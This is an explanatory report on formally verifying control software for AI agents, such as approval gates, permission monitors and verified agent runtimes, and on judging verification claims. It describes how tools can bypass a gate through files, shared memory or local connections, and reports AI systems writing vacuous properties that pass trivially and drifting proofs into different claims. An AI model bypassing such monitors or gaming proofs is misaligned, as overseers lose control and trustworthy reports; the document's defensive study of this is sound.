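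People's time can cost more than paying for the AI model. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for blockchain contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data. The proof took 39,000 lines and 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and wrote the routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. Working out how to reason about function calls took two days.

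The *TLAPS-Bench* costs are much lower, at $11 per proved target for Sol, but they exclude the work of writing the specifications and choosing the properties. They are also for proofs about models, whereas the cryptographic projects proved properties of code.

### Why system proofs still fail

Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* distinguishes formal AI systems in mathematics, which write proofs that a computer checks, from informal ones, whose arguments human experts must read. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus is formal. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that the system solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years, for a few hundred dollars in computing costs.

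Selection is part of the reason such systems can do this and still fail to prove that ZooKeeper's servers agree. AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted, or 2.5%, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, or 9%. Sol's 44.3% on system proofs is far higher, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. A mathematician can publish the nine successes and leave the other 344 problems open, but a company that wants to know whether its spending limit holds needs a proof of that limit for its own system.

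The structure of the problem matters too. Cryptographic code mostly runs from start to finish, so a proof can treat each function separately. The system in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) starts from contracts for a library's public functions and fills in the specifications and proofs beneath them. It verified two widely used Rust libraries without changing their executable code, including an encryption library that nobody had verified before. The proof of the encryption library covers only its portable version, not the versions that use special processor instructions for speed.

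An inductive invariant for a concurrent system is harder to divide, because a new fact can break other cells of the grid, as it did in the CXL proof. ZooKeeper's protocol model brings a server up to date by copying the leader's entire log. The model of its implementation can also send only the missing entries, delete conflicting ones or transfer a snapshot, and each of these adds actions that must preserve every fact in the invariant. Seven of the implementation model's nine benchmark targets remain unproved, although the model is only 1,840 lines long. The Signal proof is thousands of times longer, but it consists mostly of local claims about individual instructions.

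AlphaProof Code also had four weeks and experts to guide the specifications, while Sol's runs at maximum effort averaged under three hours per specification, without human help. A longer search, or one that divides the work as IC3Syn does, might prove more of the remaining targets, so the failure to prove them in this test is weak evidence that they are out of reach.

Agent control software falls on both sides of this divide. SoundGate has four actions and treats each effect independently, which keeps the grid small enough for current models. A runtime that restores old state after a crash and passes budgets between machines is more like ZooKeeper. For that kind of runtime, an engineer can help the AI most by supplying an abstraction, such as tracking each cent wherever it is stored, before asking for a proof.

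## Connecting the proved model to the running code

The approval gate's invariant holds in a model with five sets and four actions. The gate that a company would run is a Rust program with hash tables, a lock, a network connection and an optional log on disk. The theorem about the model does not apply to the program if the program takes a step that the model lacks, so someone has to show that it never does.

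### How refinement works

The strongest connection is a refinement proof, which shows that every step of a detailed system matches a permitted step of a simpler one. It starts from a relation between the states of the two systems. SoundGate's code stores each pending effect in a table together with the details of the request, while the model stores only the identity. A suitable relation ignores the details and requires the same identities on both sides. The proof then has three parts:

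1. Matching start: every starting state of the code corresponds to a starting state of the model. For the gate, empty tables correspond to empty sets.
2. Matching steps: if a state of the code corresponds to a state of the model and the code takes a step, the model can take a step with the same answer, and the two new states correspond as well. If the code's step changes nothing that the relation mentions, the model can stay where it is.
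3. Transferred property: if the model's step obeys the rule, so does the code's step.

Because the starts and steps match, induction on the number of steps shows that every execution of the code has a matching execution of the model. All the model's executions are safe, so the code's are too.

The proof that the code's steps match the model's would have failed for the early version of SoundGate, which released a pending effect when the agent resubmitted it with approval switched off. The model returns HELD for that submission, so the code's step has no match, and the failure would have shown which branch of the code was faulty.

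Refinement requires only that the model permit what the code does, so the model may also permit steps that the code never takes. For example, if the model lets the gate refuse a request at any time, a program that refuses every request refines the model.

A crash can change a program's state in ways its model leaves out. With its log switched on, SoundGate saves a release to disk before it answers, so it still refuses to release the same effect again after a restart. It deliberately does not save held requests, because losing one releases nothing. After a restart, an effect that was pending is in none of the gate's sets. No action in the model does this, since Decide, Cancel and Close each record something when they remove a pending effect. A refinement proof that uses the relation above would need a fifth action, Forget, that only removes identities from pending. Forget preserves the gate's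 invariant, which restricts what pending may contain but does not require it to contain anything. Khan covers crashes with a written argument and tests instead of such a proof.

Two projects established refinement as a practical method for systems software. The 2009 proof of seL4, an operating system kernel, showed that the kernel's implementation matches its specification. In 2015, IronFleet applied refinement to distributed systems using Dafny. Khan cites both and states that SoundGate has no refinement proof.

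### A verified agent framework

In May 2026, Moon and Varshney applied IronFleet's approach to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building agents. A PocketFlow agent is a graph whose nodes each do part of the job. When a node finishes, it emits an action, and the framework follows the edge labeled with that action to the next node. Moon and Varshney write that, to their knowledge, their work is the first deductive verification of an agentic framework.

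The proof connects four descriptions of the software: an abstract specification of the policy, an operational model of how the framework's main loop moves from node to node, a Dafny program that implements the loop, and the Python code that Dafny's compiler produces from that program. Dafny checks that the operational model refines the specification and that the program's methods follow the model. The step from Dafny to Python relies on the compiler being correct.

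The theorem concerns systems that receive an action a from the AI, emit an event e and move from state s to state s′. The policy is a condition Π on each such step. With M for the abstract specification and I for the operational model, the transferred property is:

```
Π_M(s_M, a, e_M, s_M′)  ⇒  Π_I(s_I, a, e_I, s_I′)
```

Given any execution of the operational model, the proof runs the specification on the same sequence of actions and obtains a matching execution. Dafny has already proved the specification safe for any caller, and therefore for this sequence, which implies that the operational model's execution is safe too. The policy covers events as well as states because it has to restrict what the software sends as well as what it records. A rejected action produces an event with no effect.

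The AI can issue four kinds of action, and the policy has three parts:

- The agent may read only files inside its workspace directory.
- It may call only tools on an approved list.
- It may take no more than a fixed number of steps.

As with the approval gate, these rules needed strengthening before the induction worked. The added facts are mostly bookkeeping, for example that the length of the recorded history equals the step counter. Dafny then verified each path through the graph in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

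The guarantee applies to the Python that Dafny generates, not to the original PocketFlow, because no proof connects the original code to the operational model. Even for the generated version, Moon and Varshney state that the theorem is about the operational model and not the running Python. When they tested the generated code with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

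The operational model also leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware faults. Concurrency matters most here because the leaks Khan measured in other frameworks came from parallel branches. A model without parallel branches cannot contain those leaks, so a proof about it would succeed whether or not the real framework had them.

### Specifications that an AI system wrote

People approved the specifications for the Signal proof, but Moon and Varshney automated that stage too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored PocketFlow's code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification, the operational model and the proofs.

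An AI that reads the code before writing the property may just describe what the code does, producing a property that is true but worthless. The pipeline therefore gives the step that writes the property a description of the interface and a template prepared in advance, but not the implementation. The pipeline then locks the property, and a later step that can see the code builds the operational model.

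Each specification must also pass three quality gates before the final verification:

1. Resolution: Dafny must be able to parse and type-check the files within 30 seconds.
2. Vacuity: the pipeline strips the inductive invariant down to a basic well-formedness condition and empties the proofs. Dafny must reject the result. If it accepts, the specification demands almost nothing.
3. Discrimination: an AI introduces a plausible mistake into the proof file, and Dafny must reject that too.

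If a gate fails, the AI may revise only the proof file. Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times on two agents, switching the barrier off in some runs for comparison. Every path passed all three gates, and Dafny accepted every final proof. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

One of those accepted proofs was nevertheless empty. It was for an agent that answers questions from documents. The agent may read only documents on a list called `allowed_docs`, and it records each one it reads in `docs_read`. The template had neither field, and its nearest equivalents were `allowed_tools` and `tool_calls`.

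In the run without the barrier, the AI saw that the agent's fields did not match the template's and wrote an operational model in which no step adds anything to `tool_calls`. The property to prove was that every entry in `tool_calls` is on the approved list. Because `tool_calls` was always empty, the property was true in every state, and it would have stayed true even if the agent had read forbidden documents.

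The gates did not catch this because they damage the invariant and the proofs and then check that Dafny rejects the damaged versions. The proof still contained real facts about step counts and history, so those versions failed as they should. No gate checked whether each safety property applied to anything.

With the barrier on, the AI could not see `docs_read`. It treated reading a document as a tool call and proved that every such call was on the approved list. This property is not vacuous, but anyone who uses it has to know that `allowed_tools` now means permitted documents.

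Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety property applies to something in at least one reachable state. Enumeration makes this easy. The modeller runs the model checker on the claim that `tool_calls` is always empty and expects a counterexample. The same method showed that the ten-agent spending limit never blocked an agent.

### Testing the gate against its model

SoundGate stores its records in hash tables from Rust's standard library, so a refinement proof would need a formal description of that library. Khan's attempt to check the code with Kani failed for the same reason, so it is not evidence for or against the gate.

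Khan tested the connection instead. The test program sends each request to its executable copy of the model's transitions and to the deployed gate, then compares the two answers and all five sets. The copy and the gate agreed in all 12 million comparisons, which used random sequences over eight runs and six keys.

A second test covered every possible request in the smallest instance that Khan had checked with TLC, which has two runs and two keys. There are 20 possible requests from each of its 729 states, and the code matched the model on all 14,580 transitions. It also matched on all 3.2 million sequences of five requests. Testing sequences matters because code can reach the same five sets by different routes and still differ in some internal detail that affects a later answer.

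These comparisons use one thread, but the real gate serves many clients at once. Loom, a testing tool for Rust, runs a small concurrent program under every possible interleaving of its threads. Khan gave it three programs in which two threads compete for the deployed gate's lock. In every interleaving, when two approvals of the same held effect arrived together, exactly one released it, and a late submission racing with a cancellation never got through.

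| Check | What it examines | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Verus, TLC and TLAPS | the model | the rules hold in the model, with no claim about the compiled gate |
| Random comparison | the deployed code, one thread | disagreements are rare for the test's mix of requests |
| Exhaustive comparison | the deployed code, one thread, two runs and two keys | the code follows the model on every transition of that instance |
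| Loom | the deployed code, two threads | the stated facts hold in every interleaving of three short programs |
| Kani | the deployed code | nothing, because the search did not finish |

The random test found no disagreement in 12 million trials. Using a standard statistical rule, Khan concludes with 95% confidence that the rate of disagreement is below about one in four million. With its log on, SoundGate handles about 12,000 requests a second, so a rate just under that bound would mean a disagreement roughly every six minutes at full load. The true rate may well be zero, but the random test alone cannot establish that. The bound also applies only to the mix of requests used in the test, whereas the proof about the model covers any mix that a caller might choose.

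The exhaustive comparison is stronger, but it does not extend to larger instances as easily as the proof about the model did. That proof relied on the effects being independent, but in the code they all share the same tables. A fault in how a table grows might appear only with more entries than four identities can create. The random comparison partly covers this by using 48 identities.

Khan also planted five faults in the gate to check that these tests could fail. The exhaustive comparison caught four, and Loom caught the fifth, the weakened check in Decide.

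To test the code outside the gate's core, Khan sent the server 180,000 malformed messages, including forged approvals and broken text, and none produced a release. The log prevents duplicate payments, but it can also block a payment that was never sent, which the model does not show. If the gate saves a release and crashes before replying, the agent resubmits the effect and the gate refuses it as a duplicate, so the payment does not go out until somebody notices.

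The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. For SoundGate it includes the Rust compiler, the standard library, the message-encoding code, the cryptographic code that authenticates decisions, the operating system, and the disk's ability to retain saved data. Khan argues that most faults in these parts would delay or drop a request without causing a release. Two more dangerous faults would be message code that turns a refusal into a release and a hash table that gives a wrong answer about whether it contains an effect.

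### Proofs about the functions that run

Lean is also a programming language, so a Lean theorem can be about the same function that the software calls. That function needs no separate model, but the compiler must still be trusted. The Signal proof is about machine code, so it does not rely on the compiler.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent runtime written in Lean and proves theorems about its individual checks. One theorem states that a file tool cannot accept a path that climbs out of the agent's directories, for example by starting with "../". The theorem covers only the text of the path. A symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another location, can lead outside even when the text looks harmless, so L3M checks for links separately at run time.

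Another group of theorems covers agents that start other agents. A new agent's permissions never exceed its parent's, but they may include the parent's own Git branches, which the parent's stored permissions do not list. The theorem about all descendants therefore limits them to the permissions stored for the first agent plus each ancestor's own branches. It stops applying if a person later grants an agent more permissions. A counterexample proved in Lean shows that descendants can exceed the first agent's stored permissions alone.

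Budgets in L3M count calls to the AI model. When a parent lends part of its budget to several children, the theorem gives:

```
sum of the children's limits + what the parent has left ≤ the parent's limit
```

This resembles the total fact for the shared spending limit, but Eisenach and colleagues prove it only for one batch of loans. That corresponds to checking one action on the spending limit without yet doing the induction over all actions. They note that covering a whole run needs an invariant that also holds through later loans, returns and updates.

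Eisenach and colleagues state that they have no safety theorem for a whole session. They prove theorems about individual checks and argue informally that the checks combine into a safe runtime. A correct path check does not protect against a tool that opens a file without calling the check. L3M addresses this by requiring a capability token as an argument to every operation on files, processes or the network. Only one module can create each kind of token, and a tool written without the right token does not compile. A program that scans the code during the build enforces this rule, but nobody has proved that the scan is complete.

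L3M also excludes any unrestricted shell that a person grants, and it has no proof that loading malicious Lean code cannot harm the computer. Its trusted base contains Lean's kernel and compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel, several ordinary programs such as Git, and the service that runs the AI model.

The narrow interface lowered L3M's success rate in a test by Eisenach and colleagues, who ran Claude Opus 5 on 37 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench. L3M's success rate was 41.7% with a shell and no review of its commands, and 27.0% with only tools whose effects it can undo or has limited in advance. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached 59.5% with its permission checks switched off. Eisenach and colleagues had not tuned L3M for efficiency, so tuning may close some of the gap to Claude Code.

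*PerMIT*'s main theorem, proved in Lean, is that every value reaching a tool with consequences, such as one that sends money, must be one that the user typed or one that the user approved, exactly as displayed, for that tool. The proof covers an executable interpreter of the memory system. It is a weaker case than its Lean proofs might suggest because, as the paper says, the proof does not certify that a deployed system matches the interpreter.

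The paper lists ten differences between the interpreter and its written specification. Some make the theorem stronger. For example, the specification lets the attacker choose everything returned by the component that reads untrusted memory. Others leave cases to proofs on paper. If a user approves some items in a batch and the batch then aborts, the specification keeps those approvals, but the interpreter does not. The Lean proof also does not cover the sharing of memories between users or the probability estimates for it.

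Writing the Lean version still improved the design. In an earlier specification, approving a value changed the stored item's label but kept its old identifier. That identifier depended on how many items an attacker had planted, so the attacker could use it to influence the protected AI. The corrected design stores a copy of the approved value under a new identifier that the attacker cannot affect.

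*PerMIT* also shows why a successful Lean build is not enough, because Lean accepts an unfinished proof with only a warning. Readers therefore have to check the list of axioms that Lean prints for each theorem, where an unfinished proof appears under a special name. *PerMIT*'s list contains only two of Lean's standard axioms.

### Why complete mediation stays an assumption

Each of these guarantees needs complete mediation. A proof about the gate cannot establish complete mediation, which depends on everything outside the gate, including every library, process and network connection the agent could use. The PocketFlow theorem has a corollary about the deployed system that assumes complete mediation.

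*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) treats the assumption in the same way. It describes an AI agent that tests a client's websites for security holes within limits the client sets. A monitor checks each request against those limits, and Lean checks the core theorems. Applying the theorems to a deployment requires, among other things, that every real effect appears correctly as an event and that each event reaches the monitor before the effect happens, and Lean does not check either condition.

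Their example also shows that the monitor must run where it has access to the information the rule depends on. The client allows requests that read a page but not requests that submit data. The operating system can identify a connection's destination, but encryption hides the type of request. A monitor that enforces this rule must therefore check requests before they are encrypted, for instance inside the tool or in a proxy that handles web requests.

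Operating-system confinement helps by closing the other routes. Khan compares several measures, which a company can combine.

| Measure | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around each tool | every tool that has one | a tool that a developer forgot to wrap |
| Scan of the source code | direct calls that skip the wrapper | calls chosen at run time, and code inside libraries |
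| Isolated network containing only the gate | all network traffic from the tool | files, shared memory and messages between local programs |
| Kernel hooks on outgoing traffic | connections and messages to any address except the gate's | files, shared memory and messages between local programs |
| Filter on system calls | file writes, local connections and shared memory | a tool that exploits a flaw in the kernel |

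The filter blocks all file writes, which is too strict for a tool that needs a working directory. Khan used Landlock, a Linux security feature, to allow writes only in one directory.

In Khan's tests, the repairs for all five Python frameworks still worked inside the isolated network, where a tool without a wrapper could not reach the outside. In another test, an unconfined tool bypassed the gate through a file, a local connection and shared memory. With the filter on, all three attempts failed.

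If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, confinement makes the tool's first attempt to connect fail with an error, so the developer finds the missing wrapper. Without confinement, the tool would send its e-mail and nobody would notice.

It also changes how the system carries out approved effects. A tool that can reach only the gate cannot contact the mail server, even after the gate returns RELEASE, so some program outside the confinement has to send the e-mail. That program becomes part of the trusted base. Placing it next to the gate also suits David and colleagues' requirement, because the program can inspect each request before encrypting it.

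The remaining assumption is that the operating system enforces its own rules. In April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade and let a program gain extra privileges. Moon and Varshney cite it as evidence that ordinary confinement relies on auditing rather than proof, and they recommend using confinement and a verified gate together.

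## Judging a verification claim and keeping it true

A vendor who calls an agent runtime "formally verified" may have proved something about the running program, or may have searched a few hundred states of a model. A reviewer can usually tell which by asking five questions, and can ask to see evidence for each answer.

### What did the check bound?

A reviewer can check a verification claim against the model checker's configuration file and final output, or against the exact statement of the theorem. These show any limits on the length of executions, the number of objects and the size of the data. A search is complete only if no states are left in the queue. For a bounded check of program code, the reviewer should also ask whether unwinding assertions were on. These assertions fail if a loop could run more times than the tool followed. Without them, a check may pass only because the tool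 stopped before it reached a fault.

A verification claim is inadequate if it gives a count of states or tests without the sizes checked, or if it is about "all executions" but has no theorem behind it. EHV's paper is better because it reports one agent and no concurrent actions, so readers can see how little it covers.

*Pre-QED* (2026) describes OSS-Verify, a verification system whose claim has exact limits. The system starts from a fuzz harness, a small program that feeds generated inputs to a software library. It proves that the harness ends normally, with no memory errors or failed assertions, for every input under 64 MB and every operating-system response in its model. The proof covers only the library calls that the harness makes. A reviewer can therefore tell that it doesn't cover a 100 MB file or a program that calls the library differently.

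Even a high pass rate on sampled tests is weaker evidence. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) compared methods on 832 sets of clinical rules, 612 of which broke a safety property. Random testing with a thousand samples per rule set passed 43 of the faulty sets. In 27 of those, the fault appeared only after a particular sequence of patient visits. A verifier using the solver Z3 found all 612 faulty sets and replayed each counterexample. When it cannot decide, it reports "unknown" instead of "safe", and a vendor's tool should do the same.

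### Is the property the intended one, and can it fail?

The reviewer needs to see the formal property next to the plain sentence it is meant to express, along with a faulty design that violates it. If nobody can produce such a design, the property may be true of every design, like the PocketFlow rule about a list that was always empty. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives an example of a property that is too weak. The checker accepts a function named `inc` that subtracts 1, because its only specification is that it turns an integer into an integer.

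Mutation testing looks for such weaknesses systematically by planting deliberate faults, called mutants, and checking that the verification rejects them. Amaral and Mendes (2025), in *MutDafny*, built a tool that makes 40 kinds of changes to Dafny code and leaves the specification alone. If Dafny still accepts the altered program, the specification may be too weak to rule out the fault. They ran the tool on 794 real programs, examined some of the mutants Dafny accepted by hand, and found five weak specifications.

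Khan used mutants to test the comparison between SoundGate's deployed code and its model. The five faults were of three kinds: swapping a release with a rejection, reversing the duplicate check, and weakening the check for stopped runs from "cancelled or closed" to "cancelled and closed". In Submit, submitting an effect for a run that has been cancelled but not closed is enough to expose the weakened check, because the faulty gate releases the effect and the model refuses it. The exhaustive comparison with two runs and two keys caught this fault and three others.

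It missed the weakened check in Decide, which matters only when a decision races a cancellation. Loom caught that fault. A vendor who ran only single-threaded tests would have caught four of the five faults and might have dismissed the fifth as harmless.

Some surviving mutants are harmless. If a programmer deletes the line that empties `pending` in the simplified gate's Cancel, all four safety rules still hold, because Decide refuses everything from a cancelled run. A mutant that refuses every request also satisfies the rules, but it is useless. A reviewer should therefore ask for an explanation of each survivor and for a check that some legitimate effect gets through. Khan's five faults cover only a few kinds of mistake, so catching them all doesn't show that the tests would catch other kinds.

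### Which assumptions and axioms does the proof use?

The reviewer should ask for the list of axioms that the proof assistant prints for the theorem and the log of a complete run, rather than rely on a status page written by the developers.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes a false lemma in libcrux, Cryspen's encryption library. The lemma claimed that a function reading 12-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4095, returns only 0 or 1. Cryspen's status file listed the module containing it as fully verified. By default, the build accepted slow modules without checking their proofs, the proof procedure skipped its work in that mode, and no automated run ever turned on the full check. Symbolic Software is in an open dispute with Cryspen, but its findings concern public files that anyone can inspect.

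The same post describes an error in libcrux's specification of decompression. For one-bit values, the specification mapped 0 to 832, but the published standard requires 0. The code was correct, so checking the proof that it matched the specification would have exposed the error, but the build accepted that proof unchecked as well.

On the day of that post, Bhargavan (2026) had set out Cryspen's position in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*: not all of libcrux was verified yet, the repository documented what was, and every change had to pass verification again before developers merged it. For modules that the build skipped, passing again provided very little assurance.

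A proof can also leave most of the difficulty in an assumption. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves by induction that an AI agent cannot reach an unsafe state in any finite number of steps. The proof assumes that each tool does exactly what its structured description states, with no side effects missing from the model. Someone could check this for a tool that changes one database field, but for a shell command, checking it is nearly the whole problem of proving the agent safe.

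### Does the proof concern a model or the deployed code?

The reviewer should ask for the file the theorem is about and for whatever connects that file to the program in production. That connection may be a refinement proof, a set of comparison tests or nothing. An answer of just "verified" is inadequate because people use the word for all three.

A list of the code outside the proof is just as important. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related Cryspen library, hpke-rs, nine in unverified code and four in the specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, but Bhargavan similarly saw bugs keep turning up over a decade in wrappers and platform-specific code around verified components.

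The verification tools belong on the list too. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that testing such tools with large numbers of generated programs revealed fifty bugs in Frama-C, which analyses C code, and others in Dafny's verifier and compiler. A compiler bug is especially hard to notice because the proof about the source code stays correct while the compiled program does something else. According to Computer Things, errors in provers are much rarer than wrong properties or assumptions, so a reviewer with little time should check the properties and assumptions first.

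### Who wrote the specification?

If one AI agent wrote the specification, the code and the tests, all three can contain the same misunderstanding. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language built for proof, and the prover accepted all 49,280 proof obligations. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent had swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys. No obligation covered the order of the fields. The connection to OpenSSH, a separately written implementation, appeared to work until the first encrypted packet failed.

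In another module, the agent encoded two bits per number, which is correct only for the smallest version of that encryption scheme. Published test values for the larger versions exposed the mistake. In both cases, the check that worked came from people who did not share the agent's reading of the standard.

A company's approval gate has no established implementation to be compared with, as an SSH program has OpenSSH. The nearest equivalent is for a second person to write the rules from the company's policy without seeing the first version. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) tries this with AI systems, one writing the specification and another the program. It has to check that the program does not simply call the specification, since such a program would pass without providing an independent check.

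### Making a vague claim exact

A reviewer who has answers to these questions can rewrite a vague claim as a testable one. For example, Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* describes Lean as a way to "mathematically prove agents will behave safely". The table gives testable versions of that claim, the conclusion of the guardrail paper and a common summary of SoundGate.

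| Vague claim | Exact claim |
|---|---|
| Lean can prove that agents will behave safely. | Lean can prove that a particular gate refuses every action that a written rule forbids, whatever the agent requests. The proof covers only actions that pass through the gate. |
| The guardrail eliminates unsafe states. | If every tool does exactly what its description states, and nobody can alter the rules or bypass the solver, no sequence of calls reaches a state that the rules forbid. |
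| SoundGate is formally verified. | TLAPS proves four rules for a model with any number of runs and keys. The deployed code matched the model in every comparison, but no proof connects them. The rules cover only effects that pass through the gate. |

### How a wider permission can break a workflow

An exact claim covers one version of the software, and companies often change permissions. When a rule doesn't depend on past events, Google's verifier can compare the old and new versions on every possible request, but that comparison isn't enough when permissions run out.

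*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for such permissions, with an enforcement core written in Lean. Each permission has a quota. When the agent requests an action, the monitor checks the permissions in order and charges the first one that matches and has quota left. It charges before the tool runs and does not refund failed calls.

Suppose an agent has to delete files A and B. The list permits one deletion of B, then one deletion of A. An administrator widens the first permission to cover either file.

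| Workflow | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| delete A, then B | allowed | blocked at B |
| delete B, then A | allowed | allowed |
| delete A twice | blocked | allowed |

After the change, deleting A uses up the widened permission, and the remaining one covers only A. Every request the old list allowed is still allowed at the start, so comparing requests one at a time finds nothing wrong. A test that deletes B first also passes.

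A better rule for choosing which permission to use up would help here but not in general. Suppose one permission allows deleting A or B, another allows deleting A or C, and each works once. If the agent deletes A, using up the first permission stops it from deleting B later, and using up the second stops it from deleting C. The right choice depends on what the agent will do next.

### Covering workflows of every length

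Shivakumar and colleagues define a revision as preserving if the new permissions admit every workflow that the old ones admitted, given the same results from the tools. To prove this, they use a simulation between the two ledgers, which record how much of each quota is gone. A simulation is a set of pairs, each made of an old ledger state and a new one, that meets two conditions:

1. It contains the pair in which nothing has been charged on either side.
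2. From every pair in the set, if the old permissions accept an effect, the new ones accept it too, and the two resulting states also form a pair in the set.

Induction on the number of calls shows that the new permissions accept every finite workflow that the old ones accepted. The argument resembles a refinement proof, with the new policy matching each step of the old one.

The widened permission fails condition 2. After the agent deletes A, the old ledger has charged its second permission, while the new ledger has charged its first. The old permissions now allow the agent to delete B, but the new ones don't. Every candidate set must contain this pair of ledgers, so no simulation exists.

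Raising a quota never blocks a sequence of calls that the old list allowed. The invariant is that each permission has at least as much left in the new ledger as in the old. When the old list charges permission j for a call, the new list also has quota left on j, so it charges either j or an earlier match k. If it charges j, both ledgers drop by one there. If it charges k, the old list must have skipped k because nothing was left there, so the new ledger cannot fall below the old one at k, and at j only the old ledger drops. The invariant therefore still holds after the call.

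Agenra recognises quota increases, permissions added at the end, and swaps of permissions that never match the same effect. For other changes to finite quotas, a Python program proposes a set of pairs and Lean checks both conditions. A wrong proposal does no harm because Lean rejects it, just as it rejects a wrong guess at an invariant.

The proofs also cover the rest of the monitor, including approvals, failed calls and addresses that the agent looks up during the task. They assume that calls happen one at a time and that tools return the same results under both policies. They also rely on the Python code that translates policies for Lean.

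### What the bounded analysis adds

A revision can fail certification without breaking anything, because the certificate's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When certification fails, Agenra searches all workflows up to a chosen number of events, using the same Lean functions that check live calls. Lean proves that a completed search finds exactly the states reachable within that bound, for the tool results and reviewer actions the user supplied.

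Each search looks for both a violation and a useful outcome. The verdict is VACUOUS if the search finds neither, BOUNDED_SAFE if it finds only a useful outcome, and INCONCLUSIVE if it runs out of budget. In one test, an agent had to send the public part of a private report to Alice once. Delivery takes six events: reading the report, extracting the public part, looking up Alice, extracting her address, getting approval and sending. The verdict was therefore VACUOUS with limits of four and five events, and BOUNDED_SAFE with a limit of six.

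That search visited 66,575 nodes in 0.8 seconds. With eight events it visited 12.3 million and took 154 seconds, so the method suits only short workflows.

### The 51 revisions

Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 revisions to test the certificates, including all 24 orderings of a list of four permissions. A separately written program explored every workflow for each revision and found that 21 revisions preserved every workflow and 30 did not. Agenra certified all 21, using the simple patterns for 16 and the proposed sets of pairs for the other five. Agenra certified none of the other 30, and replaying a lost workflow confirmed each loss.

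If the implementation is correct, the theorem already rules out certifying a revision that loses a workflow, so the result of zero out of 30 mainly tests the implementation. Certifying all 21 was less predictable and shows that the method is useful on these cases, but the test set is small and its designers also built the tool. In a separate case, Agenra could not certify a harmless reordering of overlapping permissions.

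They also tried Agenra on one real change, in which Dyad, an open-source app builder, raised its agent's free-message quota from five to ten. Agenra certified the increase, but Dyad refunds failed messages and resets the quota after a time, and the model includes neither behavior. The result therefore covers only successful messages within one quota period.

### Why preserving workflows does not imply safety

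Preservation requires the new policy to admit at least the old workflows, while safety requires it to admit nothing forbidden. A policy that allows everything therefore satisfies preservation but not safety.

In the file example, each of the two properties can hold without the other. The six legitimate workflows delete A, B or both, in either order and in one call or two. Deleting the same file twice or touching a third file is forbidden.

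| Revision | Legitimate workflows kept | Admits something forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the permission for B to cover A | 4 of 6 | yes |
| Add a second permission for A | 6 of 6 | yes |
| Raise the quota for B | 6 of 6 | yes |
| Remove the permission for A | 1 of 6 | no |
| Swap the two permissions | 6 of 6 | no |

The report task has the same problem. Agenra certifies that raising the send quota from one to two preserves every workflow. But the agent can then send the report to Alice twice, with a fresh approval each time. The search found this second send, and replaying it on the real tools confirmed it. Anyone who revises a permission therefore needs both checks.

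### When proofs stop checking

A proof can fail after a code change even though the program still behaves correctly. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) made 458 rewrites of small Lean programs, each with a Lean proof that the behaviour had not changed. They rechecked the original correctness proofs without editing them. When the rewrite moved part of a program into a separate function, 4.3% of the benchmark's human-written proofs still passed, compared with 13.3% to 26.8% of proofs by three AI provers.

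Changing a single name repaired 51 of the 54 broken human-written proofs that were eligible for this test, and 58 of 85 AI-written ones. The programs were short, so these results are weak evidence of how hard it is to repair a proof about a distributed system.

A new version of the prover can also break a proof. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes SPARK code that had been proved about seven years earlier and had not changed since, but whose proof the latest prover could no longer complete. Ochem expected the repair to take several days, but an AI agent did it in about an hour with a few hints. This is a single case, reported by an executive at AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools.

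Repair is harder when a change makes the invariant itself false. Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, reports such a case in a garbage collector, a program that reclaims unused memory. The old proof relied on no older object pointing to a younger one. A new version let programs modify existing objects, so an older object could point to a younger one, and the collector recorded these pointers.

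Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, proposed a new invariant that every pointer from an older object to a younger one is in the record. Wang accepted it after review, and Codex helped repair the proofs until the proof assistant Rocq accepted the main theorem. A later audit found that the requirements linking the C code to the theorem still included the old condition, which would have limited the guarantee to programs that never used the new feature. All the proofs had passed, so the problem could be found only by reading the requirements.

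An AI agent can cause this kind of damage while repairing a proof. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) follows a project in the proof assistant Isabelle in which ChatGPT explored proof strategies. Comparing the result with the original outline revealed changes to definitions, assumptions and the published claims. The paper calls this theory drift, meaning a series of individually acceptable edits that ends in a proof of a different claim.

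*CAPRI* (2026) guards against this by giving each repair a contract that marks which proof text the AI may edit. A repair counts only if Isabelle accepts the proof and a separate program finds no edits outside the permitted text. This keeps the theorem fixed, but when the software changes, a person still has to decide whether it is the right theorem. That review is manageable because, as Wang points out, the theorem and the definitions it uses are far shorter than the proof.
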